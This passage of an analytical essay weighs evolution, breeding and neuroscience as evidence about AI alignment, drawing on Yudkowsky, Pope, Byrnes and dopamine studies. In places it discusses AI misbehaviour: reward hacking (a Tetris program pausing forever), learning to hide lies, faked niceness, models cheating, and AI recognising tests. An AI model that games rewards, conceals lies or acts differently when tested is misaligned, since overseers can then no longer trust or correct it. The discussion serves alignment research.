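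In the same dialogue, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that a small child who keeps getting caught stealing biscuits might settle on "never steal" instead of "don't steal if you'll get caught", and never revise it. Yudkowsky replied that the Soviets had believed in this kind of psychology, which leaves out innate instincts, and had failed to produce new Soviet humans with it. That failure is good evidence that indoctrination can't instil just any values, but weaker evidence about the child, because daily life also rewarded Soviet citizens for looking after themselves and their families, despite the propaganda.

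Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *Human Values Are Contingent* (2025), where they guessed at how empathy arose. Our ancestors needed to predict each other, and because their brains were similar, each could use their own as a model of someone else's. Imagining another person's feelings made them feel some of the same things, which may be why we wince when we see someone drop a rock on their toe. An AI starts without a human-like body or brain, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself.

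They make a related guess about honesty. The genome is too small to specify every situation in which lying helps, so making people actually friendly took less genetic information than making them only seem friendly when it was useful. Gradient descent can store vastly more patterns in a model, and could produce one that is honest only where honesty scores well. They also point out that evolution doesn't reliably produce kindness even in social animals, since lions routinely kill other lions' cubs.

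Both stories give speculative reasons why AI might lack our kindness even if evolution and gradient descent are otherwise alike. Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), sees no particular reason to think natural selection favours simple solutions more than gradient descent does. The brain's capacity also counts against the honesty story. The genome is small, but a child's brain has plenty of capacity to learn when lying is useful, and many children still grow up to care about honesty. A large capacity to learn therefore doesn't rule out real honesty, though children's honesty may depend largely on innate social feelings.

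### Ice cream

Yudkowsky's best-known example is ice cream. Our ancestors evolved to like foods such as honey and cooked gazelle, and nothing available to them combined as much sugar, fat and salt as ice cream does. When ice cream arrived, their descendants liked it more than the foods that had shaped their tastes. If the ancestral world was training and the modern world is deployment, then behaviour in training failed to predict behaviour in deployment. An AI's behaviour in training might also fail to predict what it does after release.

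On Pope's account, ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children, so people inherited reward circuits that respond to those foods. When a person today eats ice cream, the circuits fire, and the person becomes more likely to seek it out. Companies then make foods that trigger the circuits as strongly as possible, because people will pay for them. Pope treats ancestral and modern people as separate training runs, in which each group simply came to like what rewarded it.

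So the ice cream example shows the effect of a new training environment, not how a finished system behaves in new situations. Pope expects two systems with different training to differ more than one system does across two situations, so treating our history as a single training run makes AI look less stable than it is. Pope's practical lesson is to avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. That isn't easy, since modern reward functions are often learned, and their designers don't know exactly what the functions reward.

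Vaniver, a writer on the LessWrong forum, replied that this was the difficulty all along. Suppose evolution's designer, if it had had one, wanted people to follow a rule $g$, "seek nourishing food". The rule that people's circuits actually taught was $f$, "seek sugar, fat and salt". For the set $A$ of foods that existed at the time, the two rules roughly agreed:

$$f(x) = g(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in A, \qquad f(\text{ice cream}) \neq g(\text{ice cream})$$

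No number of examples from $A$ could favour $g$ over $f$. A designer who knew about ice cream could add it to the examples, but one who didn't would have no reason to think $f$ needed ruling out.

Pope answered that developers aren't in evolution's position, because they choose the training data and can decide which actions to reward. Vaniver agreed that a learner doing what it gets rewarded for is a failure of outer alignment rather than inner alignment. Outer alignment fails when the training criterion doesn't capture what the designers want. Vaniver expects such failures to be common, because people will choose criteria that are simple to set up over correct ones.

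Pope is right that a person who eats ice cream has simply learned from a reward, and Vaniver is right that whoever fixes the reward rule in advance can't foresee what will trigger it. Like that person, an AI that keeps learning by reinforcement after release could find rewards its designers never considered. Developers can avoid this by keeping the weights fixed while the AI is in use and training only on experience they have reviewed, as they mostly do now.

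Contraception is a harder case for Pope than ice cream. People have to taste ice cream before the reward can teach them anything, but a person who wants sex and doesn't want children can choose contraception before having used it, which makes this a case of one trained system responding to a new option. The book's other food example, the sweetener sucralose, is weaker. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that too much sugar now harms health and fertility, so sucralose moves people closer to what evolution selected for.

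### Which part matches which

Much of the disagreement about ice cream comes from different views of what corresponds to a human lifetime.

| In humans | Pope's match | Byrnes's match | Vaniver's match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | No useful match | The engineers | The long initial training |
| Genome | Training code | Training code | Trained weights |
| Learning over a lifetime | Training | Training | Reading a prompt |
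| What an adult has learned | Weights | Trained model | What the model has taken from the prompt |

Pope matches training code with the genome because both set up a learner, and weights with the connections between neurons because both hold what the learner has learned.

Vaniver starts from a language model in use, whose weights are fixed, as a person's genome is, and which takes in new information only by reading. Its long training then resembles an evolutionary history of many lifetimes, which affects the model now only by shaping how it reads. If this comparison is right, the first interpretation of the ice-cream example works after all, because a genome from the savannah operating in a city is like trained weights responding to an unfamiliar prompt.

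Vaniver accepts that the match isn't exact. Evolution left people to learn facts for themselves, whereas pretraining puts a huge number of facts into the weights, mixed in with whatever motives the model has. The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues also favours Pope's match for short tasks. Their models were given single scenarios, with little in the prompt to learn from, and still showed large differences that came from the weights. An agent that works for a long time from its own notes might fit Vaniver's match better, if what it reads and writes changes what it pursues.

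Byrnes objects that evolution is a poor analogy for how people will build AGI. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) breaks the comparison into three parts: people run an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one; the search designs the inner algorithm, so people may not even know that it plans or learns; and the inner algorithm is intelligent without further help from the search. Byrnes expected AGI to lack at least one of these. Engineers who wanted machines with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics instead of trying to evolve the machines. People also wrote all the well-known learning algorithms themselves. Automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms take a lot of compute and rest on fairly simple principles.

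This forecast looks weaker now than it did in 2021. Byrnes acknowledged that gradient descent had given GPT-3 a limited ability to learn within its layers, but doubted that this was the right kind of learning for AGI. Language models have since become far more capable while their weights stay fixed during use, which is closer to the scenario Byrnes rejected. Byrnes didn't claim that the alternative was safer, and expected very difficult inner alignment problems either way.

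Pope's answer also leaves one worry unresolved. If modern people differ from ancestral people because they had different training, then values depend heavily on the details of training, which developers keep changing. Mowshowitz asks why this should reassure anyone. It is a little reassuring because developers can examine each new model before releasing it, but it also means that good results with one model are limited evidence about the next.

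### Breeding instead of wild selection

Some critics accept selection as a useful comparison but prefer selective breeding to natural selection, because breeders choose the environment and the traits they want. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably stay friendly across the present range of human behaviour. He thinks they might also stay friendly far beyond human ability if the breeding continued carefully.

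*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, uses dogs as its example. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The essay also argues that breeding is closer to AI training than childhood is in one respect, because breeders and developers choose what to reward. A child's brain may reward bullying or lying, and parents can't switch that off.

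The essay admits that dogs are only partly reassuring, because a superintelligent dog might replace us with better owners. Breeders also get unexpected results. Davis's pessimist describes an experiment that selected for small groups of insects and produced cannibals that ate larvae, where one might have expected insects that bred less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop produced bullies that made their neighbours lay fewer. Davis's optimist replies that a careful breeder could have foreseen this, and that developers can supervise much more densely. Evolution selected only for the survival of genes, while a language model trains on billions of examples of the output it should give. Dense supervision rules out many unwanted solutions, but only in the kinds of situation the examples cover.

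### How much the failure tells us

Mowshowitz defends evolution as evidence by imagining the opposite outcome. If people did consciously try to spread their genes, and human abilities had grown slowly and steadily, everyone would count this as good news about AI. So what we actually see must be at least some bad news. This is a sound rule of probability, but the bad news may be very small. Suppose we start at 50% that instilling a chosen goal is generally hard, and that evolution was certain to fail if so. The result then depends on how likely evolution was to fail even if instilling goals is generally easy:

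| Chance of failure if goals are generally easy to instil | Belief that it is hard, after seeing the failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 95% | 51% |

Pope's argument that no ancestor had the concept of genetic fitness puts the evolution comparison near the bottom row. Mowshowitz is right in principle there, but the evidence is almost worthless.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Most wars kill fewer than a million people, which is a reasonable starting point for a guess about the next war. But using that figure to estimate the casualties of a war already under way would be absurd, because even poor direct evidence is much better. The essay argues that AI is now like the war already under way, since researchers can observe how trained models behave in unfamiliar situations. It adds, much as Pope does, that there may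 be no reasonably sized genome that would make every adult want something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever their upbringing.

The essay's weakest argument is that people are fairly well aligned with evolution, since most want a future full of people like themselves and the human population has grown enormously. One commenter replied that people have many more children than chance would produce but far fewer than they could, and that an AI with this relationship to its training signal would count as misaligned.

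Even this critic accepts a weak version of the argument, that selecting by one criterion can produce something with other goals. Another commenter thinks the real argument doesn't depend on evolution. A large network can reach a low loss in many ways, so we can't predict from the loss alone what the network will do in new situations. That is true, and experiments on networks can test how often it causes trouble.

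Defenders of the book say its critics expect too much of the comparison. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that developers, unlike evolution, can test an AI in many environments, shape it in detail, look inside it and train it not to seek power. One defender answered that the book uses evolution only to show that the path from training to preferences is complicated. According to this defender, the book's pessimism comes from further premises, namely that some complications are hard to spot or repair, and that some appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. Other readers doubted that the book separates these steps so clearly. If the defender is right, MacAskill's points are objections to the further premises, and their strength depends on how well testing and repair work on real models.

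Another defender thinks that breeding leaves out the most important change, from having few options to having many. Telling a person that they are emperor of the galaxy wouldn't show how they would behave in that position, because they wouldn't believe it, and a capable AI might see through a similar test. Smaller grants of power can be tested, but that leaves the largest step untested. Evolution provides one example of such a step, in which people gained technology and stopped having as many children as they could. People who gain wealth or office provide many more examples, and each is a single trained learner meeting new options, which is the case Pope and Yudkowsky both want to predict.

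## The view that brains are evidence about brain-like AI only

Pope and Yudkowsky both apply their comparisons to AI in general, including language models. Steven Byrnes thinks this is too broad. He considers the human brain good evidence about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, but poor evidence about the systems people use now. This brain-like AI would learn continually from reward and plan using a model of the world that it had learned. Byrnes expects its safety problems to look more like those of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by reinforcement and planning, than like those of a chatbot. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), he says that expecting the two kinds of AI to be similar because both are AI is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals.

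The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who restates Byrnes's theory in the magazine Asterisk, accepts the same limit. He writes that if language models can reach general intelligence without continual learning, we can't learn much about AI safety from Byrnes's model of the brain. So the view depends on a forecast about AI as well as on a theory of the brain.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

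Byrnes divides the brain by whether a region "learns from scratch". In *Two subsystems*, part of a series he revised in January 2026, he puts more than 90% of the brain's volume in a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its adjustable connections start out random, so its outputs are useless at first, like those of an untrained network. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Genes wire it with fixed rules that suit the species, such as "get goosebumps when cold" or "when underfed, feel hungry and treat food as more rewarding".

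Some of these rules produce behaviour directly. For example, when a mouse sees an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means a bird of prey, a circuit in its brainstem makes it run. A mouse that had to learn this by trial and error would probably die before it learned. Other rules send training signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks these signals are the main reason a squirrel's cortex learns to bury nuts while a human's learns to win respect, though both run roughly similar learning algorithms.

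The division also explains why a brain processes the same sights twice, once in the visual cortex and once in the superior colliculus, a brainstem region. The neuroscientist David Linden cites this duplication as clumsy design. Byrnes replies that the cortex forms its own categories during life, so the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a diving bird, and can't connect those neurons to running away. An innate reaction therefore needs an innate detector outside the cortex. Pope makes the same point when he says that genes can't refer to learned concepts.

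Many researchers reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, and Byrnes lists some of them in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think the cortex contains innate specialised modules, and others think evolution gives it something like pretraining. If either group is right, some of what makes people decent may be in the cortex at birth, and an engineer who copied only the learning algorithm and the rewards would leave it out.

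Byrnes points out that the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. This is decent evidence that flexible behaviour needs a large learning region, but not that the region starts blank, since a large cortex with some innate content could be just as flexible.

### How an innate signal attaches to a learned idea

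Marblestone gives the example of feeling shame after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. On Byrnes's account, this shame involves a negative reward from the steering subsystem. But the steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist, a mistake or admiration. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the general problem of how abstract symbols get connected to the things they stand for the "symbol grounding problem".

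Byrnes's answer is a set of learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. He expects the brain to have hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in and around the striatum. Each one predicts a particular signal that the steering subsystem is about to produce, such as crying, goosebumps or laughter. One predicts how good or bad the current thought is overall, and the brain replaces thoughts that score badly.

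Laughter is an example of how this is supposed to work. In *A Theory of Laughter*, Byrnes takes up an old idea that laughter is a play signal, like a dog's play bow, which stops a mock fight from turning into a real one. He proposes that the steering subsystem contains a fixed rule that triggers laughter when there are some signs of danger, stronger signs of safety, and other people around. The rule then attaches to learned ideas.

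1. A father tickles his baby. Touch on a vulnerable part of the body sets off an innate startle reaction, while the familiar company signals safety. The rule applies, and the baby laughs.
2. The Thought Assessor for laughter receives signals from many neurons in the cortex, including some that have come to represent the father's face and his wiggling fingers. It uses them to predict whether laughter is coming.
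3. The actual laughter tells the assessor what it should have predicted. Connections from neurons that helped the prediction grow stronger, and the others fade.
4. Soon the wiggling fingers are enough. The steering subsystem can accept the assessor's prediction and start the laughter before anyone touches the baby.
5. As the child grows, the cortex learns about teasing, taboos and embarrassment. The assessor can draw on these concepts too, so the adult laughs at a joke about an awkward subject.

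A simple version of the third step is the rule

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(s-\hat{s})\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, $w_i$ is the strength of its connection to the assessor, $\hat{s}$ is the predicted laughter, $s$ is the actual laughter and $\eta$ is a small step size. A neuron that is silent when the prediction goes wrong has $x_i = 0$, so its connection doesn't change. The steering subsystem never has to learn what a joke is. It only receives a signal on a line whose meaning the genome fixed in advance.

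Goslings may be a simpler case. About 13 to 16 hours after hatching, they fix on a conspicuous object, usually their mother, and then follow it. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector picks out something mother-like and trains an assessor on whatever the gosling is seeing, and that this training then stops for good. This would explain why goslings without a mother sometimes follow a boot or a box, though Byrnes says he hasn't read enough of the research to know whether this account is correct.

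Shame is harder to explain because the steering subsystem has to react to what someone else feels. Byrnes suggests that thinking about another person's feeling uses some of the same neurons as having that feeling, so it sends a faint copy of the feeling to the steering subsystem. Innate circuits could then respond with pride when a friend is impressed and guilt when a friend is disappointed. But they could equally respond with envy of a rival's happiness or pleasure in an enemy's pain. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that empathy arose because people used their own brains to model others. If Byrnes is right, that kind of modelling isn't enough for kindness, which also depends on how the innate circuits respond to the copied feeling.

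In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes describes the innate detectors and the learned predictors as "rock-solid in my mind", but he calls the specific circuits he proposes for compassion and for wanting to be liked speculative and "oversimplified at best".

### What the neuroscience supports

Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if the cortex repeats one fairly simple design while the steering subsystem needs detailed genetic instructions. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which might require many cell types even if the regions played no part in training the cortex. Studies of single circuits are more direct evidence. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in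 the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and drive the mouse to seek company, and David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different set that helps control mating.

Songbirds provide the best evidence that rewards can depend on something learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond to whether each note is closer to or further from the memorised song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals. So the reward depends on a memory and on who the bird is singing to, as Byrnes's theory requires. But matching a note against a memory is very different from feeling ashamed in front of a colleague, and the finding doesn't show that the bird's brain makes the comparison with a Thought Assessor.

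The theory also requires many separate teaching signals instead of one general reward, and fruit flies seem to have them. A fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the part of its brain that learns associations. This makes a large set of assessors more plausible in an animal with a bigger brain, but it isn't evidence that the assessors respond to abstract ideas.

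Marblestone and Byrnes disagree about laughter. Marblestone says researchers have found the relevant circuits in tickled rats. Byrnes, in an essay he last revised in December 2024, says he can't identify the neurons that follow his rule and thinks nobody has studied them yet. Both may be right, since a circuit could produce laughter without weighing danger against safety. BrainFacts' *No Laughing (Gray) Matter* reports that people who have seizures of laughter often have damage in the hypothalamus or at the front of the frontal or temporal lobes. This is independent evidence that the hypothalamus is involved, but not that it controls laughter alone.

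Nobody has yet traced a complete path from a learned concept through a Thought Assessor to a social feeling. Marblestone expects that testing the theory properly would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. Byrnes concedes that a critic could decide that his model can't solve symbol grounding and conclude that the cortex doesn't learn from scratch.

### Ruthlessness by default

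To build a brain-like AI, engineers would need the learning subsystem and a few drives that get learning started, such as curiosity. Byrnes doesn't think they would need social instincts. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand science, other people and even ethics, and can carry out elaborate plans, but aren't moved by ethics. Nobody knows how to code a kindness drive, whereas a reward for increasing a bank balance is easy to write and would work well until the AI was capable enough to hack the bank.

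Sociopaths are useful evidence because their social feelings differ from most people's, while those of Pope's examples, blind people and people with one hemisphere, presumably don't. However, sociopaths may differ from other people in more than their innate rewards, and Byrnes relies partly on having known a couple of them.

In February 2026 Byrnes gave a more general argument. An AI that could build up companies for years, or invent new sciences, would not choose its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. He thinks the only explanations available in practice are imitation of skilled people and consequentialism, by which he means having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning are methods for doing the latter, and they select whatever actions score well. A reward for making someone happy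 could lead the AI to drug that person. A penalty for lying teaches it not to get caught, because only detected lies are penalised.

Programs trained by reinforcement have often behaved like this. One learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Such cases are strong evidence that reinforcement learners exploit gaps in their rewards, but weaker evidence about sociopathy, because a Tetris program doesn't model other people.

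Byrnes fills this gap by arguing that watching people doesn't by itself make a learner care about them. If it sees Ahmed stand in a queue and then get ice cream, it learns how to get ice cream and something about what Ahmed wants. That doesn't make it care whether Ahmed gets any, just as a hunter can understand a deer well without caring about its welfare. Caring has to come from the reward function. Byrnes thinks people usually care about others because evolution gave them unusual rewards, which he guesses would take a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code.

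If human decency depends on particular brain circuits, people show that a powerful learner can be decent, but not that a typical one would be, because all the billions of decent people share those unusual circuits. Byrnes doesn't consider it proved that an AI can be decent at all, since decency might also require growing up in a human body, among humans, at human speed. He works on identifying the circuits so that developers could build something similar into an AI's reward function.

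One commenter on the February essay argued that nothing so specific is needed. Our ancestors did better if others thought they were reliable friends, people are good at spotting fakes, and the easiest way to seem like a friend was often to be one. Developers could put an AI under the same pressure, and they can watch it more closely than friends watch each other. Byrnes answered that pretending is tiring mainly for people who already have the feelings. People can easily switch between talking about a television character and talking about the actor. He also said that a capable AI would recognise tests, and that evolution made people kinder by changing their reward function over many generations, whereas developers normally write the reward function themselves.

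That last answer is only partly convincing. Byrnes himself compares evolution to the engineers, and engineers who see bad behaviour can change the reward and train again. This might gradually lead them to a good reward function, if they can detect the bad behaviour. The underlying disagreement between Byrnes and the commenter is about whether they can detect it.

### Why language models are milder

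Byrnes agrees that today's language models mostly aren't ruthless, and he attributes this to where their abilities come from. When the next letter in a text is "a", pretraining makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context, so an observation turns directly into behaviour. People can't learn this way. Hearing a word trains the brain to predict a sound, but saying the word requires commands to the muscles of the mouth and larynx, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other.

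People copy each other, but in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes says they do it because they want to, and that this desire comes from reward. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does. Marblestone's songbird illustrates this indirect kind of imitation, since it needs thousands of attempts and a reward signal to reproduce a song it already remembers.

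A model that directly imitates people picks up their motives along with their abilities. People who are nice in ordinary text usually aren't planning a betrayal, so a model that continues such text usually isn't either. Later training can weaken this effect. Human raters can't tell sincere niceness from niceness that would end at the first good opportunity, so rewarding niceness strengthens both. Rewarding a model for passing tests favours any behaviour that passes them, and Byrnes cites users' reports that models trained this way lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

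How much this matters depends on how much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement. Byrnes attributes 99% of the ability to pretraining, and illustrates this with invented figures for a model attempting a difficult proof. The last column shows how many times the chance of success doubles at each stage.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Doublings gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
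| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After reinforcement from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3 |
| After reinforcement with verifiable rewards | 30% | 5 |

On these figures, pretraining supplies about 95% of the doublings, which is close to Byrnes's claim. But doublings are a poor guide to what reinforcement does in practice. The last eight raise a model's success rate from 1 in 1,000 to almost one in three. Doublings also don't measure changes in the model's motives, and if the reports of cheating are right, a small share of the doublings can noticeably change its conduct.

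### Whether imitation can go beyond what people know

Byrnes thinks the mildness can't last. If language models keep getting their abilities mainly by imitation, he argues, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and superintelligence will come from some other kind of AI that runs on consequentialism. If developers push language models far beyond human knowledge, they will have to add consequentialism to them. He expects a new kind of AI, but thinks the result will be ruthless either way unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

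Byrnes offers a thought experiment to show what language models lack. He imagines sealing millions of them in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People have built up new sciences and technologies since 30,000 BC with much the same brains, but he thinks the models couldn't do the same. They would need continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems lack it because their weights stay fixed in use.

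Notes can make up for some of this, but Byrnes doubts they are enough for developing a whole new field. He imagines competent adults from before linear algebra existed, each of whom works for one hour, leaves notes for the next and goes home. He thinks they would never invent the subject, because it takes more than an hour to get used to its basic concepts, however good the notes are. The alternative is to keep updating the weights. But if a model trains on its own conclusions, its mistakes become training data and accumulate. Something has to select the good ideas, and Byrnes argues that over a long enough time this selection, rather than the original human text, would determine what the model is like.

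One of the two main replies from commenters on the February essay was that a model could become a consequentialist and still keep human-like aims, because its reinforcement starts from a mind already formed by human text. They compared this to scientists and entrepreneurs, who pursue ambitious goals without being sociopaths. One commenter proposed that developers keep training the model's character for as long as it learns, and thought this more likely than not to work. The commenter noted that people also interpret new experiences in light of their existing values. Byrnes answered that continual learning needs some objective to keep it on track, and that enough continual learning would dilute the niceness a model gets from pretraining.

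The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues gives this reply modest support, since the benefit of good examples survived later training. But the later training was one fixed course of post-training on small models, and Byrnes is worried about learning that never stops. His dilution argument also assumes that the objective does not depend on character. The argument is much weaker if developers can measure good character and keep rewarding it, but the problem of undetected lies returns if they can measure only the appearance of good character.

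The other reply is that a good enough imitator of people would also imitate how people discover things. People invented writing, so a model that could not invent anything comparable would be a poor imitation. Byrnes answered that models learn to imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the process that changed the person. This is a claim about the limits of today's methods, and results that AI companies published in the summer of 2026 partly test it.

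Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described how an unreleased version of Claude improved a longstanding bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A staff member had asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself, and the bound was a by-product. According to Anthropic, the model was sceptical of its finding at first and reached the result after "some encouraging prompts". The same month, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI had used an internal model to solve ten problems on which the main results had not advanced for at least a decade. He noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success.

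Language models can now find things that no person knew, including solutions to problems that had long stumped mathematicians. This is strong evidence against the claim that they can only rearrange their training data.

These results are much weaker evidence about continual learning. They concern questions that people had already posed, and Claude needed a person's encouragement to reach its result. A computer can also check every step of a mathematical proof, which limits the build-up of errors, but someone running a company has no equivalent check. The results don't come close to testing Byrnes's sealed world, which requires AI systems to choose their own questions, build new fields on top of one another and do without human help for centuries.

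If language models owe these results largely to reinforcement, Byrnes's either/or argument still applies, but through the option he thought less likely. In that case, the reply about human-like aims matters more than the argument over what imitation can do. A correct proof is not evidence about the aims of the model that wrote it, but Byrnes has described two results that would be evidence about a model's aims. He would "definitely" be confused if a company trained a model purely by reinforcement from random weights, with no pretraining, and the model wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if reinforcement went so far that a model's written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language and the model still behaved decently.

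## Whether brains and artificial networks learn by similar rules

Pope and Byrnes disagree about what the brain can tell us about language models, but both assume that parts of the brain learn much as artificial networks do. In the AXRP interview, Pope pointed to a "startling degree of convergence" between brains and artificial networks. In this account, most of a brain's abilities come from predicting its next sensory inputs, and a smaller amount of reinforcement directs those abilities, much as post-training follows pretraining. One difference is that a child gets rewards from the start. Pope cited a method that reduces this difference by labelling text as good or bad throughout pretraining.

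That description covers learners that differ in important ways. Two systems can both learn from reward but compute it differently, change different connections in response to it, or need very different amounts of experience. Human lives would be better evidence about AI if brains and artificial networks matched on these points. A mismatch matters if it changes which values the learner ends up with.

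### Reward prediction errors

The best-supported match concerns reward. In temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the early 1980s, a learner changes its expectations when events turn out better or worse than it predicted. The size of the surprise is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the total future reward the learner expects from its current situation $s$, $r$ is the reward it now receives, and $V(s')$ is the total it expects from the next situation. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step the learner adds $\alpha\delta$ to $V(s)$, which moves it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $r + \gamma V(s')$.

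Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment and a drop of juice with a reward value of 1 follows. For simplicity, let $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$, and the value of the waiting period before the light be zero.

| Trial | Value of the light | Error when the light comes on | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
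| After many trials | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Juice then withheld | 1 | +1 | −1 |

On the first trial, the juice is a complete surprise. By the end, the juice is fully expected and the light is the surprise. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is negative at the time the juice was due, and the light's value drops to 0.5.

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. Before training, most of the neurons fired in a short burst when the monkey received juice. After several days of training in which a light came before the juice, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the juice didn't come, their firing fell below its normal rate exactly when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Nothing in the room marked that moment, so the monkey's brain must have been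 keeping time.

The match is impressive, but engineers did not develop the rule independently of animal research. Sutton and Barto drew on experiments about how animals learn, such as one in which a rat that already knows a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound added to the light. An algorithm designed to fit animal behaviour was likely to resemble some process in animals. It could still have failed to match the dopamine neurons, since nobody used recordings of them to design it.

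A later result is stronger in this respect because the idea came from AI first. Researchers had improved game-playing programs, sometimes by a factor of two or more, by having them predict a range of possible rewards instead of one average. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) tested whether mouse brains do the same.

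In such a system, some channels give more weight to good surprises and others to bad ones. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a channel that weighs both kinds of surprise equally settles on a prediction of 5. One that gives good surprises three times the weight settles on 7.5, where the weighted surprises balance ($3 \times 2.5 = 1 \times 7.5$). One with the opposite weighting settles on 2.5. A reward of 6 would then be a bad surprise for the channel predicting 7.5 and a good surprise for the other two.

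Dabney and colleagues gave mice drops of seven different sizes in random order. In response to the same 5-microlitre drop, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired significantly above their usual rate and 10 fired significantly below it. The differences were stable from one half of the data to the other, and both kinds of neuron appeared within a single mouse. The neurons that weighed good surprises more heavily also had more optimistic predictions, as the theory requires.

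### The challenge to the prediction-error theory

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that dopamine signals something else. Their model, ANCCR, looks backwards. When a reward arrives, the animal searches its memory for events that came before rewards more often than chance would explain. It then converts "how often did the tone precede a reward?" into "how often will a reward follow the tone?" with Bayes' rule:

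$$p(\text{reward} \mid \text{tone}) = p(\text{tone} \mid \text{reward}) \, \frac{p(\text{reward})}{p(\text{tone})}$$

The two models usually predict similar dopamine signals, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the predictions differ. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, about every 12 seconds. If the prediction-error theory is right, the first drops should cause the largest dopamine response, because they are the least expected. But the response grew with experience in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they hadn't needed to learn to like sugar.

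Another test is more directly relevant to values. The team taught mice that a tone predicted sugar, then stopped giving the sugar. The mice soon stopped licking, but the tone kept producing a dopamine response long afterwards. Standard temporal-difference models would reduce the tone's value to zero. In ANCCR, the association changes only when rewards arrive, so it persists when they stop. If human learning works like this, something a person found rewarding in childhood could remain somewhat attractive long after the rewards ended. But a tone that predicts sugar is a very simple case, and people can also keep a value because they have come to endorse it.

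Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) defended the prediction-error account of dopamine in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Their mice learned that one odour led to water 75% of the time. Some mice then also received water at other times without warning, and their licking and dopamine response to the odour both fell. Other mice received the same extra water after a different odour. They kept licking in response to the first odour as before, and their dopamine response to it fell much less.

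Temporal-difference learning explains this through the term $-V(s)$. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, so the odour is less of an improvement on waiting. For example, if the value of waiting rises from 0 to 0.3, the prediction error at an odour worth 0.75 falls from 0.75 to 0.45. Extra water that has its own odour leaves the value of waiting low. A simple backward-looking count gives the same answer for both groups, because the original odour preceded half of all the water in each.

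The result depends on how the model represents the time between trials. The simplest temporal-difference model has no representation of waiting, and it fails. Adding one is the kind of adjustment that critics object to in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, where they argue that repeated changes make the theory less simple and harder to refute. Qian and colleagues partly answer this objection. They trained recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next, to predict reward, and the networks developed much the same representation of waiting without anyone building it in.

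The ANCCR side replied in a January 2026 preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, that mice may treat two odours that lead to the same water as partly the same. Every reward would then still follow a familiar kind of cue, which would protect the original association. This is plausible, but it rescues the theory by adding an assumption about how the animal represents its situation.

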